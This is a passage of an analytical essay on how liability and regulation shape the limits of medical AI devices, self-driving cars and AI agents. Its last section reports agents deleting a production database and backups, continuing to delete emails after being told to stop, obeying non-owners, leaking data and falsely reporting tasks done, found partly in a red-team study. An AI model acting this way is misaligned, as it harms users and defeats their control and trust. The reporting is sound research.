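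FDA rules make this match between trial and label almost automatic. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's authorisation summary, lists the conditions for devices of this type. The maker must supply clinical data that support the indications for use, with accuracy figures for each disease and each possible result. It must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The label must warn users not to screen for anything outside those indications. Under these rules, a company with no fear of lawsuits would have ended up with the same label after the same trial.

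The company chose the trial, and it could have tried to detect glaucoma as well, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. Cost is one reason not to, since a rarer disease requires a larger trial. The trial's plan called for at least 149 people with retinopathy. Because 24% of participants had it, about 630 participants would be enough. The same plan would need about 7,450 participants for a disease that affects 2% of patients.

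Abràmoff and colleagues give a different reason, which is that early detection had been shown to be worthwhile for retinopathy but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. Neither reason involves liability. Still, the software did not flag six participants with signs of possible glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. Because the label excludes glaucoma, the company could argue that the test had not failed those two people.

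### Who answers for a wrong result

Abramoff argued in an interview with the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, that the software's creator should be liable for the diagnosis because a primary care doctor who orders the test leaves the diagnosis to the software. The company took this position early, and *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* noted in 2019 that the system carried malpractice and liability insurance.

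The AMA adopted the same principle in *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), which states that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability", for example through insurance and in their contracts with users. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), a resolution submitted to one of the AMA's sections, reprints the policy and records that the AMA reaffirmed it in 2025. The policy does not bind courts or companies, and doctors stand to benefit from it because they would otherwise be the obvious people to sue. The FDA set the limits of IDx-DR a year before the AMA adopted the policy, so the policy cannot have caused them.

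The company's own stance is older and could have influenced the limits. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a review, describes Abràmoff's version of the rule, which makes the creator liable if the clinic used the device properly and on label. A doctor who tests a patient with blurred vision or uses another camera takes back the liability risk. The label marks where Digital Diagnostics' responsibility ends, as the operational design domain does for a carmaker in Germany, so a maker that accepts liability has a reason to keep the label narrow.

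Liability gives the maker a reason to stick to one disease, but a rough calculation suggests that this reason matters only if claims are fairly common. Abramoff and his co-authors put the payment from public insurance at $55 a test. In the trial, the software missed 4 sight-threatening cases among 819 people. If, to use an invented figure, one such miss in 100 led to a successful claim of $500,000, the expected damages would be 4/819 × 0.01 × $500,000, or about $24 a test. That is a large part of the $55, some of which the clinic keeps. If only one miss in 1,000 led to a claim, the expected damages would be about $2.40 a test. Adding glaucoma would raise the expected damages but not the fee, which pays only for a diabetic eye exam.

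Adverse-event reports seem to be rare so far. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database, which covers authorisations and reported problems, lists one for all tests of this type, from 2025. It concerned raised eye pressure and glaucoma, which these tests do not screen for. Such a report does not establish that a device caused any harm.

Contracts can also change who pays. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned, Abràmoff and colleagues point out that a developer can cap its total liability to a hospital or obtain an indemnity for harm that the hospital's staff cause.

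Accepting liability can also widen the use of a product. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava say that settling who was liable helped doctors accept the test. A doctor who expects to be sued for a computer's mistake may not order the test, so the developer's promise to accept liability brought in clinics that would otherwise have stayed away, though it did not change which patients were eligible.

### How the limits have changed

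The indications on the LumineticsCore label are the same as in 2018. The company has tried to add a cheaper handheld camera, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports a trial of the adapted version in 626 people. The label still names only the Topcon NW400.

Competitors have gone further. Eyenuk's EyeArt test works with three cameras and reports two levels of disease, more than mild and sight-threatening, according to its FDA indications form. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) announced trials of a third test on portable and tabletop cameras with one image per eye. All three tests screen for the same disease.

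Each maker would face much the same law if its test missed a case, so liability is a poor explanation for why one test works with three cameras and another with one. A better explanation is which cameras each company paid to test, and when. Because the three makers face such similar law, comparing them cannot show whether liability kept all of them to one disease.

### Tools that advise a doctor

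An assistive tool gives its findings to a clinician, who decides what to do with them. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision. Assistive tools can cover much more than autonomous ones. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes an assistive tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

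ChestLink, which Saenz and colleagues mention as an early autonomous system with European approval, also reads chest X-rays. Its developer lets it write reports by itself only for X-rays it can confidently classify as normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Similarly, mortgage lenders can let a model approve applicants but not refuse them.

Liability would produce this pattern, because an assistive tool's maker can expect the radiologist to face most claims. The need for accuracy would produce it too, because a radiologist can dismiss an assistive tool's false alarm, whereas nobody rereads an image that ChestLink has reported as normal. As with BMW's two driving systems, supervision and liability change together. The FDA's rules for retinal tests add a third cause, since a tool that diagnosed ten eye diseases by itself would need ten sets of accuracy figures. Assistive tools also need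 evidence, but their makers can design studies around a clinician who will catch some errors.

Doctors' own liability gives them little reason to avoid autonomous tools. Saenz and colleagues describe eight situations that legal scholars have distinguished. The scholars expected a doctor to be liable in only two of them, when the doctor ignores correct, standard advice from the software and when the doctor follows wrong, unusual advice. Mock jurors tended to excuse the second. Saenz and colleagues expect that following a rigorously validated system will usually protect the doctor, but add that the law won't be clear until courts decide cases.

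### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

American device law offers a way to separate the effects of regulation from those of liability, because it removes most liability for some devices and leaves it in place for others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law injury claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Premarket approval sets safety requirements for each device, and a state jury that found an approved design unsafe would in effect be adding its own. Patients can still sue a maker that departed from what the FDA approved.

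Most devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. EyeArt and AEYE-DS took this route, which generally leaves makers open to lawsuits. IDx-DR took a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with moderate risk, and *Riegel* did not decide what protection that route gives. The makers of autonomous eye tests therefore cannot count on FDA authorisation to protect them from lawsuits.

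If fear of lawsuits narrows indications, makers of devices with premarket approval should have widened theirs after 2008 compared with makers of other devices. The change around 2008 is more informative than a comparison of the two groups in a single year, which would be misleading because riskier devices go through premarket approval and the FDA demands more evidence for them.

Galasso and Luo ran a test of this kind on new products. They followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, during which 16 of the firms faced 37 mass litigations with 215,483 individual cases. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendant introduced new products in the affected category about 40% less often. Its competitors in the category also slowed down, but by less. Introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and closely related categories showed no decline.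 After *Riegel*, lawsuits against devices with premarket approval became rarer, and the slowdown in new products disappeared.

This is good evidence that lawsuits reduce what device makers offer, at least for a while. It covers only new products and lawsuits already filed, so it doesn't show whether firms narrow the indications of existing products or respond to lawsuits they only fear. A firm facing thousands of cases may slow down because they take up its managers' time and its money, which would not happen to a firm that expects only a few claims. The products that defendants introduced afterwards also had fewer and less severe adverse events, which suggests that the firms may have used the time to fix them. Suppliers of implant materials, by contrast, stopped selling for that use entirely because it earned them almost nothing.

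### Insulin systems with and without a maker to sue

Automated insulin systems read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose from a pump. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. Users could temporarily raise the target to 150, for example during exercise, but could not lower it. People who build their own systems with open-source software such as OpenAPS or Loop choose their own targets and can change the limits on how much insulin the software may deliver. The volunteers who write that software disclaim liability and tell users that building and running it is at their own risk.

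Nobody accepts liability for the do-it-yourself systems, and their settings are the widest, as the theory predicts. The volunteers also do not ask the FDA to approve their software, and their users are unusually committed people who assemble the system themselves. Any of these differences could explain the wider settings.

Medtronic's history suggests that the regulator, rather than liability, kept the 670G's target fixed. The 670G had premarket approval, so *Riegel* already protected the company from most lawsuits over the design. In 2023 the FDA approved a successor, the 780G, whose users can set a target as low as 100. Medtronic had the same legal protection for both, so a change in liability cannot explain the wider range. A more likely reason is evidence that the newer algorithm could safely aim lower. The risk of lawsuits could still have somewhat influenced the first design, since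 the protection has exceptions and Medtronic has a reputation to lose.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah removed a regulatory barrier for one company's medical software without changing liability. State licensing law prevented Doctronic, which has a medical chatbot, from letting its software renew prescriptions without a doctor's decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some enforcement for companies that test AI under its supervision, and it signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country.

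The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title, sets the terms. The state will not treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, and will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Injured patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic. The company must also cover any losses that the two state agencies suffer from the project.

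A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and photographs the old label or bottle.
2. The software checks a national prescription database, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests.
4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor if anything looks complicated.

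The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on a list of more than 170. The list includes common medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, depression and diabetes, as well as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. It omits insulin, lithium and digoxin, for which a small dosing error can be dangerous.

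Doctors check the software in three phases. They review every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they sample 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The signed contract defines the first phase by number of patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes it as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean many more checks.

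Doctronic agreed to pay for harm and went ahead as soon as the state lifted the licensing rule, so the rule, not liability, had been keeping its software out of prescribing. Liability may still have affected the details of the pilot. The company wrote the proposal that became part of the contract, and its executives told Fierce Healthcare, for *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that they had chosen a pilot that minimises risk. But a company seeking the state's approval would also have chosen a low-risk pilot, even if someone else paid for mistakes.

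An insurer's price for the liability would show more about what it costs. The contract requires Doctronic to have enough financial resources to run the system responsibly, but not to carry insurance. A young company with few assets and no insurance could be unable to pay damages for a serious injury, so liability would give it less reason to limit risk than it gives a richer firm. The list of drugs and the doctors' checks would have to limit the risk instead.

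About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the programme was still in its first phase. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so the software had not yet renewed any prescriptions by itself. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where the software and its supervising clinicians had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

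Doctors' organisations want tighter limits than Utah's. Under a policy the AMA adopted in 2026, AI tools for work that includes diagnosis and prescribing must operate within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. LumineticsCore could meet that condition because a doctor orders each test. The later phases in Utah probably could not, because the patient goes straight to the software. The AMA asks developers of autonomous tools both to pay for mistakes and to accept less autonomy, so if a developer did both, it might look as if liability had led it to narrow what its tool may do.

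In May 2026 Utah also considered a tighter limit, which would require Doctronic to have access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider before renewing a prescription (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*). This would exclude patients whose records the company cannot obtain, but it would not change Doctronic's duty to pay for harm.

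## Level 3 withdrawn and driverless fleets expanded, 2025 to 2026

Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot about a year after raising its top speed to 95 km/h. The revised S-Class it unveiled in January 2026 came without the system. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that American owners had been paying $2,500 a year to use Drive Pilot. BMW confirmed in March that it would drop its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series.

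Both companies turned to Level 2 systems that work in more places and leave the driver responsible throughout. Mercedes's new system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, follows the navigation route from start to finish, even in dense city traffic. A footnote in Mercedes-Benz's factsheet, *MB.DRIVE* (2026), states that its assistance systems "do not relieve the driver of their responsibility". A related feature will allow hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (2026) reported that Germany would get the motorway feature at the end of 2026 and the city system in the first half of 2027. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reported that selected Californian owners would get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027.

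BMW's Level 3 option cost €6,000 and worked only on dry roads at temperatures above 3°C. Its replacement costs €1,450 in the iX3, the first model to have it. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), the replacement steers on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches, stops at red lights in German cities, and is approved in 60 countries.

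### What the companies said and what others inferred

Mercedes's spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a better one was two or three years away. The company also cited middling demand and high production costs, according to TechYes' *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped*. Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in America was another difficulty. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the company to make a profit, BMWBlog reported. Neither company mentioned liability, though Mercedes, like Volvo before it, had a reason to avoid the subject.

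S&P Global lists the shift of liability to the manufacturer first among the causes of the retreat, ahead of development cost and regulation, and says it also explains the systems' low speeds and narrow operating conditions. It bases this on the legal rule itself and gives no figures for the cost of the liability. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that low demand was only part of BMW's problem, because the company had never solved the handover from car to driver.

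The failure of its lidar supplier, Luminar, is the least convincing explanation for Mercedes pausing Drive Pilot. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, infers that losing Luminar capped the system's expansion. But by Dnistran's account, Mercedes ended the Luminar contract in 2024. That December it won approval for the higher speed, and it kept selling the system for another year. Losing Luminar could have delayed a successor, but it did not stop the existing product.

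Development cost alone could explain the withdrawal. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability*, a Reuters report, cites a McKinsey survey in which developing a Level 3 system for highways cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. If a carmaker earned $3,000 more on each Level 3 option than on a Level 2 one, an invented but generous figure, it would need 250,000 buyers to recover the extra $750 million. Mercedes sold about 2.1 million cars and vans in 2025, but it offered Drive Pilot only on the S-Class and the EQS.

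Damages look small next to that. In the earlier example, the carmaker expected to pay $10 per 1,000 km on a dry motorway at full liability, so a car that drove itself for 2,000 km a year would cost its maker $200 in damages over ten years.

Regulation also made Level 3 harder to sell. Each country must write the UN's Level 3 rule into its own law before anyone can use such a system there. Few had done so, which left Germany as the main market. A separate UN rule for Level 2 lets carmakers sell one system much more widely, so BMW can spread the cost of its new system over many more cars.

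Narrow limits and liability are not competing explanations, because liability might be the reason for the limits. If fear of claims had kept Drive Pilot slow and customers then refused to pay for a slow system, liability would have ended the product indirectly. The claim that fear kept the system slow is the weak part of this account, given that Mercedes raised its speed for existing owners free of charge.

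The company's later plans are also hard to explain as an attempt to avoid liability. In June 2026 Georges Massing, a Mercedes executive, told Dickmann (2026) that the company was designing a Level 3 system for motorways at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. By November the plan seems to have changed. The technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that a company can enter a market too early, and Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reported that Mercedes now meant to skip Level 3 and sell Level 4 cars after 2030. Either plan would expose Mercedes to larger claims than Drive Pilot did, in the Level 4 case because there would be no driver to share the blame.

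Still, the switch resembles what mortgage lenders did when they moved borrowers just below the 43% threshold. Both carmakers moved their customers to a product for which the customer is responsible, and allowed that product to do more. Almost nothing except liability changed at the mortgage threshold, whereas a Level 3 car also needs duplicate steering, braking and power supplies, because nobody is ready to step in if one fails. The new European product liability rules, due in December 2026, gave both firms another reason to withdraw Level 3 early, though those rules also cover the Level 2 software they kept selling. Liability may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the evidence that cost and weak sales caused it is much stronger.

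### Waymo pays for its crashes and keeps expanding

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has no driver to blame and no private owner whose insurer pays first, yet it has kept adding cities, roads and vehicles. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas and preparing to enter about a dozen more, as well as ten other countries, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026). It had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly with $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In one week that October, it added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

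Waymo's liability for crashes comes mostly from ordinary state law, and no single American statute makes it liable for all of them. If a Waymo car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company for negligence as the car's operator, or for a defect as the software's developer. Some states add their own rules. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Massing, describing the same division of roles from a carmaker's side, said a robotaxi operator needs its own approval because it carries the liability and the insurance.

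Waymo's liability share is still below one because other road users cause many of its crashes. Its cars were in about 182 crashes with a reported injury over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Of those crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, in which the driver behind is usually at fault. The totals do not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit another car from those in which another car hit the Waymo.

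Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. The approximate counts below are the published rates for crashes with a serious injury or death, multiplied by the miles driven.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
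| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |

Waymo's overall rate was 95% lower than the human rate for serious crashes and 82% lower for crashes with any reported injury. The human figures leave out freeways. They also depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, and Waymo corrected for that only in the any-injury comparison. Correcting the other comparisons would raise the human rates.

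An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage than Waymo had reported. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four areas. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but a higher rate than humans in Austin. The study's results differ from Waymo's partly because police-reportable crashes include those that injure no one. Waymo was also new to Austin in 2024, and the estimate there is based on few miles.

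Crash counts include collisions that Waymo did not cause, so insurance claims are the better guide to what it pays. In December 2024, researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a comparison of claims against Waymo and against human drivers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, third parties made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injury. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have faced 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance.

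Those counts allow a rough estimate of what liability costs per ride. If an injury claim costs $200,000 and a property claim $10,000, both invented figures, Waymo's claims would total $490,000, or about 2 cents a mile. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 33.3 million miles and 4.08 million rides in California for the third quarter of 2026. That is about 8 miles per ride, including the nearly half of all miles driven without a passenger. Expected damages would therefore be about 16 cents a ride, compared with about $1.90 for a fleet that drove like the average human. Neither amount is large enough to make a company leave a city where people pay $20 for a trip.

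However, an operator can lose more from a crash than it pays in damages. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. For a driverless operator, *L* in the rule *m > βqL* therefore has to include the chance of losing its entire business.

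Other harms cost the operator almost nothing. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report. They also rarely lead to claims, since a patient would have to prove that the delay caused harm, so liability gives Waymo little reason to keep its cars off the routes that ambulances use.

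### How Waymo opens a new area

Waymo widens its limits in steps, and it collects evidence at each one:

1. The cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel. In July 2026 Waymo was at this step with a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.
2. The cars drive with nobody behind the wheel, but carry only employees.
3. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list. Houston's service carried more than 100,000 such riders between February and August 2026.
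4. Anyone with the app can ride.

Service on freeways, at airports and for unaccompanied teenagers comes later, each after its own trial. In Dallas, Waymo called driverless freeway testing the final step before it offered those routes to the public. The process has become faster. Waymo had not yet started employee-only rides in Denver, San Diego or Tampa in early July 2026, but it began opening service there to the public at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

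Two months of local driving cannot show that serious crashes are rarer than with human drivers. If a fleet has no such crash in *n* miles, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a fleet needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. Even Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, falls short, since average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash. Waymo must therefore rely on evidence from its older cities and use the local steps to find whatever is different about the new one.

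The steps also limit the company's losses while the accident probability *q* is uncertain. A few cars that carry employees can cause only a few crashes, even if they turn out to drive badly in that city. A firm with no liability would have less reason to take these steps. But regulators and the public would also punish a careless launch, as they severely punished Cruise.

Waymo also narrows its limits at times. It stopped freeway rides in the spring of 2026 and began to bring them back at the end of July, more than two months later. The law on who pays for a freeway crash did not change in those months, so *β* stayed the same, and the pause more probably reflected what Waymo had learned about *q* or *L*. The cause of an earlier delay is less clear. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not offer freeway rides until November 2025. Freeway crashes happen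 at high speed and cost more, so liability might explain some of that delay, as might the difficulty of freeway driving.

Waymo's expansion into Europe may provide a better test. The company plans to start its European service in London and Munich and has hired Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims. Because German law makes a car's keeper strictly liable, Shavell's theory predicts that Waymo will be slower in Munich than in London to start driving in conditions that stay dangerous despite reasonable precautions.

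### Tesla's two services

Tesla offers supervised and driverless driving under one brand. Its Full Self-Driving system is Level 2 and works on city streets as well as highways. Its driverless taxi service began in part of Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and Tesla began removing those employees from some cars in January 2026. In February, Claims Journal described the service as small, with plans to reach a handful of American cities by the middle of the year. Waymo remained the clear leader in the United States in October, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

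Tesla sets almost no geographical limit where its customer is responsible, but a tight one where Tesla is. Liability would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in human supervision, as with BMW's two systems.

A Florida lawsuit shows that Tesla can be held liable even when the driver is also responsible. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, looked away to find his phone, and the car went through a junction and killed a young woman. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The total of about $243 million was nearly twice the full compensation. A judge later upheld the verdict.

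Part of the victims' case against Tesla was that it had designed Autopilot for highways without junctions but let drivers use it anywhere. If carmakers respond to such verdicts, they can be expected to start blocking Level 2 systems on roads they did not design them for. Tesla's newer system still worked on city streets six months after the verdict, but one award is a small sum for a company of Tesla's size, and Tesla can say it designed the newer system for those streets.

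### China assigns responsibility to the manufacturer

China began permitting Level 3 driving as the German carmakers were withdrawing it. On 15 December 2025 the industry ministry approved two models for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. A Changan saloon may drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and a car from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Fleet companies linked to the two carmakers run the cars, so ordinary buyers cannot yet use the systems.

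The 2023 trial rules place the main responsibility for accidents on the organisation that runs the cars, and require at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of liability insurance. Wu (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* that on 25 August 2026 China's legislature began its first reading of a revised road traffic law, which may replace part of these rules. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for any traffic violation an automated car commits while the system is active. A driver using a Level 2 system remains fully responsible.

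The draft clause decides who deals with the police after a traffic violation, such as running a red light. Wu does not say whether it also decides who compensates an injured pedestrian. A finding that the manufacturer's system broke a traffic rule would still help an injured person claim from the manufacturer. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, interprets the draft as also shifting responsibility for crashes to manufacturers.

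Wu reports that carmakers had been wary of mass-producing Level 3 systems because no national law settled who was responsible. If so, a clear rule could lead them to offer more even though it makes them liable for more. By contrast, the lenders that DeFusco and colleagues studied did have a rule, but they refused loans in its first year, when nobody had yet tested it in court.

A researcher could compare the speeds, roads and weather that carmakers apply for before and after the law takes effect. Applications would be more informative than permits, because the ministry may grant less than a firm requests. The comparison would have three weaknesses:

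- Only two models had permits at the start, and both belonged to a trial.
- A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, perhaps close to the law, and would change the limits by itself.
- Carmakers have been able to read the draft since August 2026 and may already be designing for it.

The same firms' Level 2 systems, whose rules stay the same, would be a reasonable control for changes in demand and technology, though not for the safety standard. A sharper test would compare the kinds of limits carmakers set. A rule about violations gives a manufacturer a reason to exclude places where its cars misread signals or temporary signs, but much less reason to exclude a foggy expressway, where a car can crash without breaking any rule. If carmakers added only the first kind of limit after the law, liability would be a more likely cause than the standard.

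In July 2025, BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, voluntarily promised Chinese owners of cars with its God's Eye driving system that it would pay for losses from accidents during automated parking. Owners could report the damage to BYD instead of their insurer, so their premiums would not rise. BYD added no new restrictions on where the cars could park when it made the promise.

BYD's promise to pay for parking losses is weak evidence about liability in general, because the losses are so small. Suppose a car scrapes something once in 10,000 manoeuvres, at a cost of $1,000, and parks itself 300 times a year. BYD would expect to pay $30 a year for each car, probably less than the promise is worth as advertising. Mercedes leaves its drivers responsible for much the same task, and states in its factsheet that they must monitor the parking process. Comparing where the two companies let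 their cars park would keep the manoeuvre roughly the same while liability differed. Supervision would differ too, but a person watching from the driver's seat makes less difference at walking pace than at 130 km/h.

### Why fleet operators and private-car makers respond differently

A fleet operator can lower *q* in ways that a carmaker cannot. Waymo cleans its sensors, replaces worn tyres and decides which version of the software every car runs. It could also keep all its cars off freeways when it found a reason to. A carmaker can send updates, but it cannot make an owner fix a cracked windscreen or stay awake for a handover, so it has to set limits that are safe for its least careful customers. Mortgage lenders that relied on brokers had the same difficulty and withdrew most.

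The two businesses also earn money differently. Waymo collects a fare for each trip, so serving a new district or freeway brings in revenue that can cover the expected damages. Mercedes charged a flat price for Drive Pilot in Germany, so extra kilometres brought in no income to cover them. BMW could have charged by the kilometre, but it struggled to find customers at any price.

Data may matter most. Waymo drives about 2.6 million miles a week in California alone. At that rate, it takes less than six weeks to reach the 14 million miles needed for a meaningful result on serious crashes. If 5,000 private cars each drove themselves for 500 miles a year, always in traffic jams, they would need almost six years and would produce no data on driving at 130 km/h. The private-car maker therefore has to guess *q* for longer, and a cautious firm guesses high. Fleet cars also record their own crashes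 from every side, which reduces the cost of arguing about who was at fault.

Carmakers can supply the vehicle and leave another company to run the driverless service. Mercedes is testing an S-Class robotaxi in Abu Dhabi and working with Uber on ways to deploy one. Massing told Dickmann that Mercedes would provide a roadworthy vehicle, while responsibility for the driverless service would shift to the operator. Mercedes could still have to pay if the vehicle were defective, but the operator would decide where the cars drive and pay for most of what went wrong.

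## Who pays when an AI agent errs, and what agents may do by default, 2023 to 2026

Waymo owns its cars, writes their software and collects the fares, so an injured person knows whom to sue. But if an AI agent books the wrong flight, the loss could fall on the user who gave the instruction, the developer that supplied the agent, the airline that took the order or the bank that released the money. Each can also restrict the agent. The developer chooses the default settings, the user can change them, and airlines and banks can refuse to deal with agents.

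### What a permission scope consists of

The scope starts with the accounts an agent can sign in to, such as email, a calendar or a bank. A user can often grant only part of an account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can read its user's Google Calendar but not change it. Tools are the programs an agent can operate, such as a web browser, or a command line that lets it run almost any instruction on a computer. A spending limit caps the amount per purchase or per month, sometimes only for certain shops or goods. Anything beyond these limits must pass an approval gate.

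A user can limit an agent through software or through written instructions to the model, but written instructions are much weaker. In April 2026 a company founder said that his coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus, had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with one call to a cloud provider. Two months earlier, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. The programmer Patrick Lambert (2026), who recounts both cases in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that the software around the model must enforce the limits, because a model may not follow its instructions. A login without permission to delete backups would have protected the founder's backups whatever the model did.

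Shapira and colleagues tested AI agents with almost no software limits. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messages, tools and a lasting memory. They had email accounts and unrestricted command lines, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. One shut down its own email program in a dispute over a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

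The participants were trying to break the agents, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often. It therefore provides little evidence about *q* in the rule *m > βqL*. A developer deciding which actions to allow has much less data than Waymo has from its 271 million miles of driving.

### What agents may do by default

In September 2026, OpenAI released Dots, agents that run continuously, each on its own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that a dot works across the apps its user connects. The user sets the dot's goals, decides what it may do by itself and can add custom rules. A separate check runs before the dot acts.

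Purchases go through a stricter gate. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for American subscribers to its Pro plan, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a payment card once.
2. The agent finds the goods, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the agent was allowed to buy.
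4. The card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

OpenAI does not intend the approval requirement to be permanent. It expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, purchase category or time period.

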